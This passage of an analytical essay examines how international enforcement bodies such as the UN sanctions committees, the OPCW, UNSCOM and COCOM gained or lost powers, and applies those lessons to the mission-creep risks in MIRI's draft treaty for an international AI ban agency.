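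The court struck down the order on Resolution 1373 because it let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism, which went further than the resolution required. It also struck down the main part of the order on the 1267 list because listed people had no effective way to challenge their listing in court. The judges held that ministers could not override such basic rights under a vaguely worded act, and that only Parliament could do so, in clearly worded legislation.

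Parliament restored the Treasury's freezes within two weeks through a temporary law, which it replaced with a permanent one before the end of the year. The ruling therefore gave people less relief than it first seemed to, but it did force elected politicians to take responsibility for powers that ministers had given themselves. If states enforced an AI ban through executive orders, national courts could have a similar effect, but they would offer little protection where a legislature was willing to approve the same powers.

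#### The rule of 2011

In September 2010 the EU's General Court annulled Kadi's second listing and said European courts would keep reviewing such cases fully until the UN itself offered adequate protection. Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson, proposed changes to strengthen her office, and in June 2011 the Council reversed the unanimity requirement. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off the list unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it. Without unanimity, a member can still refer the case to the full Council, but Biersteker and van den Herik report that the Council has never overturned a recommendation to remove someone.

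Under the old rule, any one of the committee's 15 members could block a person's removal from the list. Under the new rule, a person whom the Ombudsperson has recommended for removal stays on the list only if all 15 members agree.

Kadi applied to the Ombudsperson, and the committee removed him in 2012. The European Court of Justice confirmed his victory in July 2013, almost twelve years after his listing. His case also suggests that a larger mandate can protect freedom. The Ombudsperson's mandate grew in 2011, partly at the office-holder's suggestion, which made the Council less able to punish people arbitrarily.

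### What the Ombudsperson has achieved

By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions, according to the UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). The committee had decided 102 of them after a full review, granting 71 and refusing 31. The successful petitions lifted sanctions on 66 people and 28 organizations. Removals have continued since, including one in June 2025.

Petitions have succeeded 70 percent of the time overall, but the rate has fallen. Kreuder-Sonnen counted 55 successes in the first 69 decisions, up to mid-2017, or about 80 percent. By early 2021 the total was 62 out of 84 (United Nations (2021)). Subtracting the mid-2017 totals from those of 2024 leaves 16 successes in the 33 decisions since mid-2017, or just under half. One likely explanation is that people with the clearest cases applied first. There may also have been better evidence against later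 petitioners, or a less generous reviewer, but the totals alone can't show which of these factors mattered.

The record of lawsuits suggests that people now use the Ombudsperson's office in place of the courts. Biersteker and van den Herik count 50 legal challenges to UN listings that ended between 2000 and 2023. Of the 19 cases completed before the office opened in 2010, 18 concerned the 1267 list. Biersteker and van den Herik found no new challenges to that list after 2017, while 13 cases against other UN lists ended in that period. Part of the change is due to some courts now declining to hear people who have not yet gone to the Ombudsperson.

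The office's main limit is that it covers only one list. In August 2025, 536 of the 879 names on the Council's lists (61 percent) were outside the Ombudsperson's mandate. They include people sanctioned over conflicts and weapons programmes in countries such as Libya and North Korea, who face much the same asset freezes and travel bans but have to use the focal point instead.

A European court annulled the EU's restrictions on Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler, in April 2021, and the EU lost its appeal two years later. The UN lifted its travel ban on her in October 2023, after she applied through the focal point with the Libyan government's support, but kept her assets frozen.

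In July 2024 the Council tried to reduce the difference through Resolution 2744. The new focal point is supposed to gather information for up to four months, spend two months in dialogue with the petitioner and the states involved, and write a confidential report. Malta's ambassador, Vanessa Frazier, told the Council that petitioners would also learn the reasons for the decision, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Approves More Transparent Procedures*. But the focal point may not recommend removing a name, so the 2011 rule cannot apply, and one committee member can still keep a name on the list. When Biersteker and van den Herik completed their study, the Secretary-General had not appointed anyone to the post, largely because the permanent members disagreed.

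Even for people on the 1267 list, the Ombudsperson lacks some powers that a court would have. The office can't order governments to hand over evidence. By 2024 it had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified material. But in the two cases it completed during the previous six months, seven states did not answer its requests. Petitioners can't appeal a refusal to delist them. They may apply again only with relevant additional information, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners*.

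Even after a successful petition, banks and other private firms may keep treating the former listing as a sign of risk, just as they react to FATF's grey list without being ordered to. National governments can also add their own penalties. In Guinea-Bissau, the authorities prevented people on a UN list from running for office, which the sanctions did not require.

### When emergency powers become permanent

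The Council loosened its control over listed individuals but kept its power to legislate. Kreuder-Sonnen, who has developed a theory to explain such differences, calls the changes after September 11 "authority leaps". Unlike mission creep, an authority leap gives an organization a lot of power suddenly and publicly, and the organization justifies it as necessary to meet a crisis.

He gives several reasons to expect such powers to last. An international organization rarely takes them without at least the silent consent of its strongest members, who then have an interest in keeping them. Rules that require unanimity or large majorities make past decisions hard to repeal. International law also changes through practice, so an act of doubtful legality can serve as a precedent for the next one, as Resolution 1373 did for Resolution 1540.

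Emergency powers tend to become permanent, but they don't always. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations summary of his 2019 book, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the outcome depends on whether defenders of the powers can convince a wider audience that they are proportionate. This is easiest when people still feel threatened and the measures seem to work, and hardest when the alarm has faded and the measures violate rights that nearly everyone accepts. If the defenders succeed, the result is a ratchet and the powers stay in place, but if they fail, the organization has to make concessions to keep its authority.

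He also applies the theory to other organizations. After the WHO took on unusual powers during the 2003 SARS epidemic, its members wrote many of those powers into permanent rules. They restricted some of its authority after the 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out milder than feared.

The theory fits the Council's record quite well. The permanent members generally wanted to keep both the terrorist list and the power to legislate, so their preferences can't easily explain why one changed and the other did not. The Council debated Resolution 1540 when fear of terrorists with nuclear weapons was high, and the resolution restricted the sovereignty of states, which few members of the public would protest to defend. The dispute over the list peaked between 2006 and 2012, when fear was receding and named people could describe what the sanctions had done to them. A Canadian federal judge compared one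 listed man's position to that of the accused in Kafka's *The Trial*.

However, persuasion may have mattered less than listed people's access to courts that could bind powerful governments and disrupt enforcement. Campaigners and UN officials made strong arguments about fairness for years, but the Council gave them only the focal point, an office that received delisting requests. It created the Ombudsperson after the 2008 judgment had threatened to make European governments stop enforcing the list. Kadi could bring his case because a European regulation had frozen his own property. A state that disliked Resolution 1540 had no comparable court where it could sue the Council.

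The other UN lists are a harder test for the theory. They also restrict the rights of named individuals, and people on them have won cases in court, but the Council still refuses to give them a reviewer who can recommend their removal. Perhaps the threats from North Korea or the war in Libya still seem serious enough to justify the measures, or perhaps 13 scattered lawsuits put less pressure on the Council than the early wave of terrorism cases did. The first explanation fits the theory, but testing it requires a measure of alarm that doesn't depend on already knowing the outcome.

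The rise of ISIL caused new fear, which should have strengthened those who wanted unrestricted powers. The Council did extend the list in 2015, but it kept the Ombudsperson and has repeatedly renewed the office. This suggests that limits on a power can become entrenched, as the power itself can.

Vabulas (2020), reviewing Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), raises two other objections. First, powers that outlast a crisis may simply be sensible reforms if the old procedures were inadequate. Second, the theory might amount to the claim that modest changes last while extreme ones don't, in which case an organization could gain sweeping powers through a series of modest steps. She also asks whether arguments can succeed without the consent of the strongest states, since those states may be controlling the organization throughout. In the 1267 case, they eventually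 consented to the reforms, but only after the courts had made it harder for them to refuse.

Kreuder-Sonnen doubts that the reforms deserve much celebration. In 2017 the al-Qaeda, ISIL and Taliban lists together had 392 individuals and 85 organizations, almost as many as before the Ombudsperson began work. Listed people still had to clear their own names. Once they had a fair chance of doing so, most critics lost interest, and the system became easier to defend. The rollback affected procedure far more than scope. Critics of an AI ban agency could likewise win a good appeals process without reducing the agency's reach.

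### Powers that expire and powers that don't

The Council gives some powers an end date and lets others continue until it revokes them, often within the same set of sanctions.

North Korea is the clearest example. In 2006 the Council first imposed sanctions over the country's nuclear tests, with no end date. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to investigate violations, which it had to renew every year. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March 2024, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the panel's mandate ended on 30 April. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, and other governments saw this investigation as the real reason for the veto. Russia said it would have accepted the panel if the Council had agreed to review the sanctions themselves every year.

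Russia could shut down the panel by itself by vetoing its renewal. It couldn't end the sanctions by itself, because the United States, Britain or France could veto a repeal. North Korea therefore remained under the same prohibitions, with fewer people checking whether states obeyed them.

Some monitoring continued. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team. Because the team has no Council mandate, Russia cannot use its veto to shut it down, but governments outside the group can more easily dismiss it as partisan.

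Iran's sanctions went in the opposite direction. The Council imposed them in a series of resolutions between 2006 and 2010 and lifted most of them after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015. The negotiators knew that Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the agreement, so they made their return the default. If any state still in the agreement complained to the Council of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The power to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

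France, Germany and Britain made the complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision failed a week later. The lifting of the sanctions had looked like a successful contraction for nearly ten years, but they returned on the night of 27 September without any Council vote to reimpose them.

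Russia and China called the return legally void and said they would not recognize it. The United States had tried to use the same procedure in 2020, after leaving the agreement, but nearly all the other Council members rejected its right to do so. An automatic rule can formally restore a power, but states still have to enforce it.

| Power | If members can't agree | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the ISIL and al-Qaeda list | They continue | In force without an end date since 2002 |
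| Ombudsperson for that list | The office closes | Renewed until June 2027 |
| Sanctions on North Korea | They continue | Survived the 2024 dispute |
| Expert panel on North Korea | It closes | Closed in April 2024 |
| Relief from sanctions on Iran, after a complaint | It ends | Sanctions returned in September 2025 |

The first two rows show a gap in the protection that Kadi and others won. The Council last extended the Ombudsperson's office in 2024, for three years (Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*). If a permanent member vetoes the next renewal, the office will close but every name will stay on the list. The people listed would lose their best way to get off the list, without any government having to argue that they deserved to stay on it.

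A sunset clause on the wrong power can therefore make an organization weaker or more oppressive. If an AI ban agency's inspectors needed unanimous renewal, one government could stop the inspections while the ban remained in force for everyone else, and most of the burden would fall on honest states. If the appeals body expired but the penalties did not, a deadlock over renewal would leave sanctioned people and companies with no way to appeal. The founders could reduce both dangers by making inspection and appeals permanent and setting end dates only for penalties and emergency powers.

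## Comparisons across organizations, including those that shrank or closed

The IAEA, FATF and the 1267 committee are familiar examples because their mandates expanded, so their histories can't show how common expansion is. Suppose states had set up 100 enforcement bodies, of which 20 gained major new powers, 50 stayed much the same and 30 closed. A critic who chose three of the 20 would find expansion every time, although only one in five of all the bodies had expanded. Organizations that close after a few quiet years also leave few records, so researchers are less likely to write about them.

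Case histories can still show how expansion happens, but to learn how often it happens, researchers have to choose organizations without regard to whether they grew. Most large samples consist of bodies that lend money, deliver aid or set technical standards, and few of these enforce anything.

### How many organizations die

*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) reports that the number of intergovernmental organizations rose from 59 in 1945 to 283 in 2014. The 54 institutions in Lall's dataset have roughly doubled their combined income since 2000, but he doesn't adjust the figures for inflation. American prices rose by about 46 percent between 2000 and 2018, so the real increase was closer to a third. The dataset also leaves out organizations that closed before donor governments began to evaluate them.

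Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2020) traced about 560 intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. Julia Gray studied international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52 percent as working, 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as "zombies", which still exist officially but make little progress towards their goals.

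The two death rates differ partly because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study covers a much longer period, which includes both world wars. Neither is an annual rate, and a death doesn't always mean that states gave up a power. The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, for example, but much of its work passed to the United Nations. Still, if zombies count as failures, nearly half of Gray's organizations had failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that international bodies normally grow.

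Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra found in 2021 that organizations with larger secretariats were less likely to cease to exist. A large staff may help an organization survive, or states may give more staff to the organizations they value most. The finding doesn't show that large secretariats acquire more subjects or powers.

### Moving into new fields, and out again

Liu used 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organizations, published between 2007 and 2024, to test the theory that organizations follow their leading state's priorities. Advertisements describe what new employees will do, which may differ from the work described in the founding treaty. Liu sorted 3,106 of the advertisements by topic and trained a language model on these to classify the rest. A job that covered three topics counted as one third of a job for each.

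This measure detects changes that don't appear in formal mandates. UNESCO is the UN body for education, science and culture, and the fields states have assigned to it have hardly changed in decades, but education now makes up a smaller share of its advertised work. At the IAEA, only about 60 percent of the work concerns energy, and much of the rest concerns health, the environment and agriculture. That breadth is only weak evidence of mission creep, because promoting nuclear technology was always part of the IAEA's job.

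Liu then studied two events that suddenly made an issue more prominent, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the negotiation of the Paris climate agreement in 2015. The leading state is the member with the largest economy, and its speeches at the UN General Assembly indicate whether it has begun to care more about the issue. Liu compared each group with a control group of organizations, such as an African livestock bureau, that work on distant subjects. If climate work rose by 30 percentage points in one group and by 5 in the control group, the estimated effect would be 25 points.

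In organizations whose leading state had become more interested, the share of work on AI and telecommunications rose by about 24 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and the share on the environment rose by about 27 points around the Paris talks. The other organizations showed no clear change.

The AI result is the less secure of the two. Few jobs dealt with AI itself, so Liu had to combine them with telecommunications jobs. Liu also classified the United States, China and Indonesia as states that had not made global AI governance a priority, although all three had mentioned AI in their speeches. This classification had reasons behind it, such as the American preference for national rules and industry self-regulation, but it moved every organization led by those three countries into the group that the theory expected not to expand.

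The most useful test of the ratchet idea is what happened after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2016. Climate change remained a problem, but the incoming American government cared much less about it. In the following year, the climate share of new work at US-led development organizations fell by about 26 percentage points relative to those led by other states. Across all US-led organizations, the estimated fall was about 9 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. The evidence for contraction is therefore strong only for development organizations.

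A bank can reverse this kind of expansion by changing whom it hires, without a vote or any loss of legal power. Liu also measures shares of work, so growth in one subject means decline in another unless the whole staff grows. An IMF official complained in an interview that new climate economists were replacing traditional macroeconomists.

Liu also examined whether governments had paid for the expansion in advance. Among 90 organizations, an increase in donations reserved for climate work did not predict more climate hiring the following year. This suggests that officials acted on their own initiative, although governments can express their wishes in board meetings or private conversations. Interviews with 14 current or former staff support the view that senior managers try to anticipate what the leading state wants. At the Caribbean Development Bank, staff and many members wanted more projects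 with private companies but made little progress because Canada was not interested. The bank did more work on gender, which Canada cared about.

Decline can also lead an organization to look for new work. When demand for IMF loans fell in the 2000s and the Fund planned to cut jobs, its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, said it needed to stay relevant. Senior officials promoted work on trade and oil, and later on climate and health. When the Fund's leaders tried to take up vaccines, the United States resisted because it considered the subject too far from the Fund's expertise.

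#### UNESCO and UNDP

UNESCO's move into bioethics in the 1990s is harder to explain by the interests of a leading state, because the United States had left in 1984 and did not return until 2003. Bioethics, which deals with moral questions in medicine and biology such as whether to allow human cloning, was closer to the WHO's mandate, and UNESCO had no expertise in it.

UNESCO's officials made up for their lack of expertise by recruiting outside specialists to an international committee on bioethics, which they set up in 1993. The specialists made the organization's proposals look authoritative and kept a potentially divisive subject from turning into a political dispute. Governments did not deadlock over the issue, and they adopted declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics in 2005. Neither declaration is legally binding, so UNESCO took on a new subject without gaining power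 over anyone.

In this case, the officials chose the field first and found the experts afterwards. This weakens the assumption that an organization will stay out of a field because its staff know little about it. It also complicates the theory that experts expand a mandate because they see new problems through their own training.

Leaders don't always want to expand their organization's work. The political scientist Nina Hall, who studied how UN bodies responded to climate change, found that heads of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) differed in how far they wanted to move beyond its core work. James Gustave Speth, an environmental lawyer who ran it from 1993 to 1999, promoted sustainable development. His successor, Mark Malloch Brown, cut the headquarters staff and concentrated on fewer services. He took over after several years of falling core funding, so he may have had little choice.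 But the IMF's leaders looked for new subjects under the same financial pressure, which suggests that leaders' preferences matter too.

### When staff escape control

Changes in subject matter don't show whether states objected to them. In *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022) examined unwanted behaviour directly in 17 cases at 16 UN bodies, counting the World Tourism Organization separately before and after a reorganization.

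Because slack is difficult to observe, the researchers inferred it from four responses by member states: hiring an outside evaluator, creating a monitoring committee, cutting the budget and reducing the staff. An organization that had faced at least three of these responses scored 1, the maximum, and one that had faced none scored 0. The researchers also scored four features of each organization: how widely its leaders shared authority within it, whether its managers or its member states controlled staffing, how much access outside groups had, and how vague its mandate was. They then looked for combinations of features that regularly occurred with slack.

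Two combinations of conditions accounted for nine of the eleven cases of slack. Managers controlled staffing in both. In the first, outside groups also had wide access, and in the second, authority was widely shared and the mandate was vague. Slack appeared in ten of the eleven cases where managers had more control over staffing than states did, and in one of the six where states had more. At the World Tourism Organization, control of staffing shifted towards member states between the two assessments, and the slack score fell from 1 to 0.3.

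The first exception is the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which scored only 0.3 even though its managers controlled hiring. It had a precise mandate and centralized management, and it relied heavily on short contracts, which gave employees less time to develop a shared outlook. The second is the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which received the full score even though donors controlled many of its posts. Its mandate was vague, and an incomplete merger of two older bodies allowed its parts to blame one another. Only some of its members were donors with power over staffing, so the rest had little control.

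The IAEA's score of 0.3 came from a single budget cut. None of the four features that favour slack was present: its mandate was precise, its director-general kept tight control, member states dominated staffing and outsiders had limited access. This fits the history of safeguards, in which states requested or approved most of the expansion. But Heldt and colleagues relied on a 2012 inspection report for information about the agency's internal management, and the dispute over the state-level concept had only just begun that year.

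Heldt and colleagues acknowledge a more general weakness, which is that their method detects slack only after states have punished it. States may also cut a budget for unrelated reasons. The method will miss staff who expand an agency in a direction that members like or haven't noticed. The same UN inspection reports supplied much of the evidence on both slack and its supposed causes, so a critical inspector could have made both look worse. Since slack includes laziness and poor management, eleven cases out of seventeen is not an estimate of how often organizations exceed their mandates.

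#### The WHO and the WTO

Cortell and Peterson (2021), in *Autonomy and international organisations*, observe that earlier research identified when organizations can act independently but did not explain when and why their officials are likely to do so. They examine this question at the WHO and the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their earlier work on the same two organizations stressed professional staff, who are more likely than officials on loan from governments to have goals that differ from those of states.

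WTO members normally make new trade rules by consensus, so staff can't extend the rules on their own. But rulings in trade disputes take effect unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject them. The judges of the WTO's Appellate Body could therefore interpret trade agreements in ways that a powerful member disliked, and that member could not overturn the result.

Several American administrations accused judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body of creating obligations that members had never accepted. The United States could not cancel the rulings, but appointing judges required consensus, so it blocked new appointments. By December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges to hear new appeals. Heldt and colleagues treat this as a clear case of staff exceeding their mandate, but they also mention that the Trump administration may have wanted different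 things from its predecessors. In either case, one government disabled an enforcement body without persuading the other members that the body had exceeded its powers.

#### Does control make organizations work better?

Lall argues that closer supervision by states would make international bodies worse, although critics of these bodies often assume it would improve them. States create an organization for a common purpose, but each later has reasons to push it toward decisions that serve that state's own interests. He considers this a greater danger than disobedient staff.

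To test whether independence improves performance, Lall combined performance ratings by five donor governments and a network of 18 donors with a survey of senior officials at all 54 institutions. Institutions with more independence in practice performed better, but formal independence made no clear difference. In Lall's account, staff gain practical independence by building alliances with charities, businesses and other organizations, and by doing work that governments find hard to monitor. Good results then make it harder for governments to interfere.

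Member states can keep an organization obedient without making it effective, as the food agencies in Rome show. Heldt and colleagues found little or no slack at either FAO or the World Food Programme, but FAO ranked 44th of the 54 institutions in the donors' ratings, while the World Food Programme ranked 11th.

Lall's results depend on how officials describe their own independence and on the judgement of rich donors, who may prefer organizations that share their priorities. They also don't show that independent staff keep to their mandate, since an organization could perform its original task very well while taking on several others. His sample doesn't include FATF, the IAEA or any body that inspects weapons.

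### Three enforcement bodies with different outcomes

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the UN inspectors in Iraq and the Cold War export control committee COCOM all restricted dangerous technology. The OPCW gained major new authority, while the other two bodies closed. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate of expansion, but they help identify what determines whether a body expands or closes.

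#### The OPCW gains the power to name attackers

The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. During Syria's civil war, OPCW investigators could report that someone had used chemical weapons, but they had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the Security Council gave that task to a separate team run jointly by the UN and the OPCW. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate.

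Western governments then turned to the OPCW's members, none of whom can veto its decisions. Britain, which had a further reason to act after the nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in Salisbury in March 2018, led the campaign for a special session. On 27 June the members voted 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, so 71 of the 106 would have been enough.

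Russia and other opponents argued that this changed the convention without a proper amendment. They had a practical reason to prefer an amendment, which a single opposing vote can defeat. That November they also failed to block the budget that paid for the new work. In April 2020 the OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's right to vote.

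Members authorized the expansion openly, so it was not mission creep. It showed that a majority can give an inspectorate a power that a large minority rejects, if the voting rules allow it. The OPCW can now make accusations, but it has little power to punish, since it still can't arrest anyone or impose economic sanctions.

An enforcement body can have a strong formal power that its members never let it use. Since 1997, any OPCW member has been able to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No government made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years, possibly because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

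#### The inspectors in Iraq close

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to enter any site they chose, but Iraq often obstructed them.

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff. Its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used the commission to spy on Iraq. In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. They entered Iraq in November 2002 and left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

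UNMOVIC never resumed inspections, because the United States and its allies searched for weapons themselves. UNMOVIC kept an office in New York for four more years, paid for with Iraqi oil revenue. Its mandate had no end date, and Russia wanted a formal finding that Iraq had disarmed before UNMOVIC closed. Some experts suggested turning it into a permanent inspectorate for biological weapons and missiles, which had no inspectorate of their own. The Security Council instead ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining.

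The four-year delay is some evidence of a ratchet, since a body with no inspections to do survived until no permanent member was willing to save it. But the body didn't gain a new mission in that time, even though its staff had rare skills and supporters had proposed one.

#### COCOM loses its target

From 1949 the United States and its allies used COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, including computers. COCOM had a small office in Paris and no founding treaty. Members generally needed unanimous consent to export a restricted item.

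COCOM's export control lists expanded and contracted several times as its members' fears and commercial interests changed. They grew during the Korean War, then shrank in 1954 and 1958 because European governments wanted more trade with the East. In the 1980s the Reagan administration pressed for stricter controls. Its case became stronger in 1987, when it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

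The collapse of the Soviet Union removed COCOM's purpose, and its members closed it on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a member. Governments exchange information through it but decide on their own exports, so no member can veto another's sales. International coercion weakened, but national export laws remained, including those the United States later used to restrict sales of AI chips to China.

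| Body | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Gained the power to name attackers in 2018 | A two-thirds majority, after Russia's veto blocked the Security Council |
| UN inspectors in Iraq | Closed in 2007 | Invasion ended their task, and no permanent member vetoed closure |
| COCOM | Closed in 1994; a weaker body replaced it | Its target collapsed, and members no longer wanted its veto |
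| WTO Appellate Body | Stopped hearing new appeals in 2019 | The United States blocked the appointment of judges |

### Which findings apply to enforcers

Liu's finding about leading states applies to enforcement bodies, except in how those states exert influence. Powerful governments drove most of these outcomes, but more through votes, vetoes and war than through quiet changes in hiring. A development bank can move into climate policy by recruiting climate economists. An inspectorate can recruit experts on a new technology and study it from a distance, but it needs legal authority to enter a laboratory. Hiring is therefore more likely to expand what an enforcer analyses than what it can compel people to do.

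The quick contraction that Liu found at development banks may not happen at enforcement bodies, because a formal power with no end date continues until states repeal it. The sanctions on North Korea, for example, remained in force after the panel that monitored them ended. For enforcement bodies, the rule that applies when members disagree probably matters more than how interested the leading state is.

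Heldt and colleagues' result on staffing is relevant to any organization, but UNSCOM shows that control by member states can harm an inspectorate. Staff on loan from governments may be less likely to pursue their own aims but more likely to serve their home government's. UNMOVIC reduced that risk by using UN employees, but this also made it more independent of member states, which is the condition Heldt and colleagues associate with slack.

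Lall's case for independence also applies only partly to inspectors. Governments have stronger reasons to interfere with an inspector than with an aid agency, since they may want to hide a violation or accuse a rival. But the people who rate aid agencies mostly want them to do more, whereas an inspected state has an interest in being left alone. An independent enforcer that makes mistakes can also harm people in ways an inefficient aid agency can't, as the early sanctions lists did. Better performance is therefore a reason to protect inspectors from political pressure, but it doesn't remove the need for appeals.

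Death rates of economic organizations are the least reliable guide to the future of an AI ban agency. Many such organizations fade because their members lose interest, while the Iraq inspectors and COCOM closed after the government or alliance they targeted had fallen. A body that enforces a permanent, worldwide ban has no comparable end point. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons that members of the convention had declared, but the OPCW kept operating because someone still had to check that no one made new ones.

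## Where draft AI ban agreements leave room for expansion

No AI ban agency has existed, but researchers and campaigners have written rules for one, and the wording of those rules affects who could widen its mandate. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft has fifteen articles, and the paper includes a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and expect governments to negotiate the details.

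Under the draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other members. A secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect data centres and classify research. The Council would appoint the secretariat's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them early.

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs need no permission. Anyone who owns a chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

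### Definitions that officials can change

Article II defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions in physical, social or digital settings. Scher and colleagues admit this may be too broad and think a final text should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They chose a broad definition because banning only machine learning might push researchers towards other kinds of AI.

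The definition forbids very little by itself, since most of the obligations depend on how much computing a project uses. The term "dangerous AI activities" is more important. It covers anything that substantially raises the risk of superintelligence, including early steps towards it, and the technical body may elaborate and modify the category. Credible information about these activities is also the ground for a short-notice inspection, so a wider category would give states more reasons to ask for one.

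Article II also creates a presumption that developers who break the training limits without authorization are trying to build superintelligence. If the technical body lowered the reporting limit from 10²² operations to 10²¹, this presumption would apply to a laboratory that used 5 × 10²¹ operations without reporting it, even though the same run would have been allowed the day before. Article XII allows states to use force against projects that aim to build superintelligence, so this technical change could also expand the set of lawful military targets. Any force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and force against a small training run would be unlikely to meet that standard.

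Training runs above 10²² operations may use only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains, so every new method is forbidden for these runs until officials add it. The range of forbidden methods therefore grows with each invention without anyone deciding to expand it, although the founding states would have accepted this growth when they agreed to a whitelist.

### Thirty-day emergency orders

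The Director-General can issue an emergency order alone when waiting would pose a security risk. The order can change the training limits, the size of cluster that owners must declare, or the boundaries of forbidden research. It takes effect immediately and lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which requires both the United States and China to agree.

This is close to the safer rule in the earlier example of two states and a veto, because the old limit returns if the United States and China disagree. If the Director-General cut the cluster limit from 16 chips to 8, and the United States approved but China refused, the limit would go back to 16 after a month.

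However, the treaty does not specify whether the Director-General may issue the same order again. If so, thirteen consecutive orders could keep the limit at 8 for a year without China's consent. China might be able to veto each order, since every Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, but the Director-General could answer that the treaty guarantees that an emergency order stays in force for thirty days. Recalling the Director-General would probably need American agreement, because the Council acts by consensus. China could also refuse to approve the next budget, though that would put the whole inspection system at risk over one limit. The founders could close this gap by adding a sentence that forbids repeating an order the Council has not approved.

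When the agreement begins, Article V gives states 120 days to find their large clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. A thirty-day emergency order covering thousands of smaller clusters could expire before inspectors had found most of them, which would give the Director-General a practical reason to ask for more time. An order to stop publishing a line of research would be easier to carry out quickly.

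### What it takes to loosen a rule

The draft is less clear about how ordinary changes are made. Article III lets the technical body propose new technical definitions and safeguards, which suggests that the Council has to approve them. Article XIV lets the technical body change many definitions itself, subject to the Council's veto. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter account of the draft, also describes the Council's role as a veto.

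Under the first reading, the Council must approve a change, so an inattentive government blocks it by staying silent. Under the second, the Council only has a veto, so the change takes effect if no government objects. This makes mission creep possible, though one objection from the United States or China would stop it.

The same veto could create a ratchet, because either government could refuse to relax a limit that both had tightened. Scher and colleagues regard this as a strength, since it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken the rules. They acknowledge that overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions on the public for little or no benefit, and they propose careful review as the safeguard.

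Emergency orders are more likely to tighten rules than loosen them, because it is much easier to argue that a lax rule threatens security than that a strict one does. The technical body can exempt projects such as medical tools or self-driving cars, even when they exceed the main training limit. Exemptions would reduce the harm done by the ban, but they would also give officials a say in which industries could build large models.

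Article XIII affects who can argue for or against a change to the limits. The technical body may test models that developers have lawfully trained and use the results to decide whether the limits need revising. It may give other states a summary of the results, and the Director-General decides whether to release the details. The United States and China would receive everything under Article X, but a smaller country that doubted the need for a stricter limit would find the evidence much harder to check.

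Smaller countries would also have little power over the treaty. They may recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them. An amendment takes effect for all parties once the Council agrees, so a decision by two governments could create new obligations for every country that joined. All parties can attend a review conference every three years, but no article gives the conference power to change anything.

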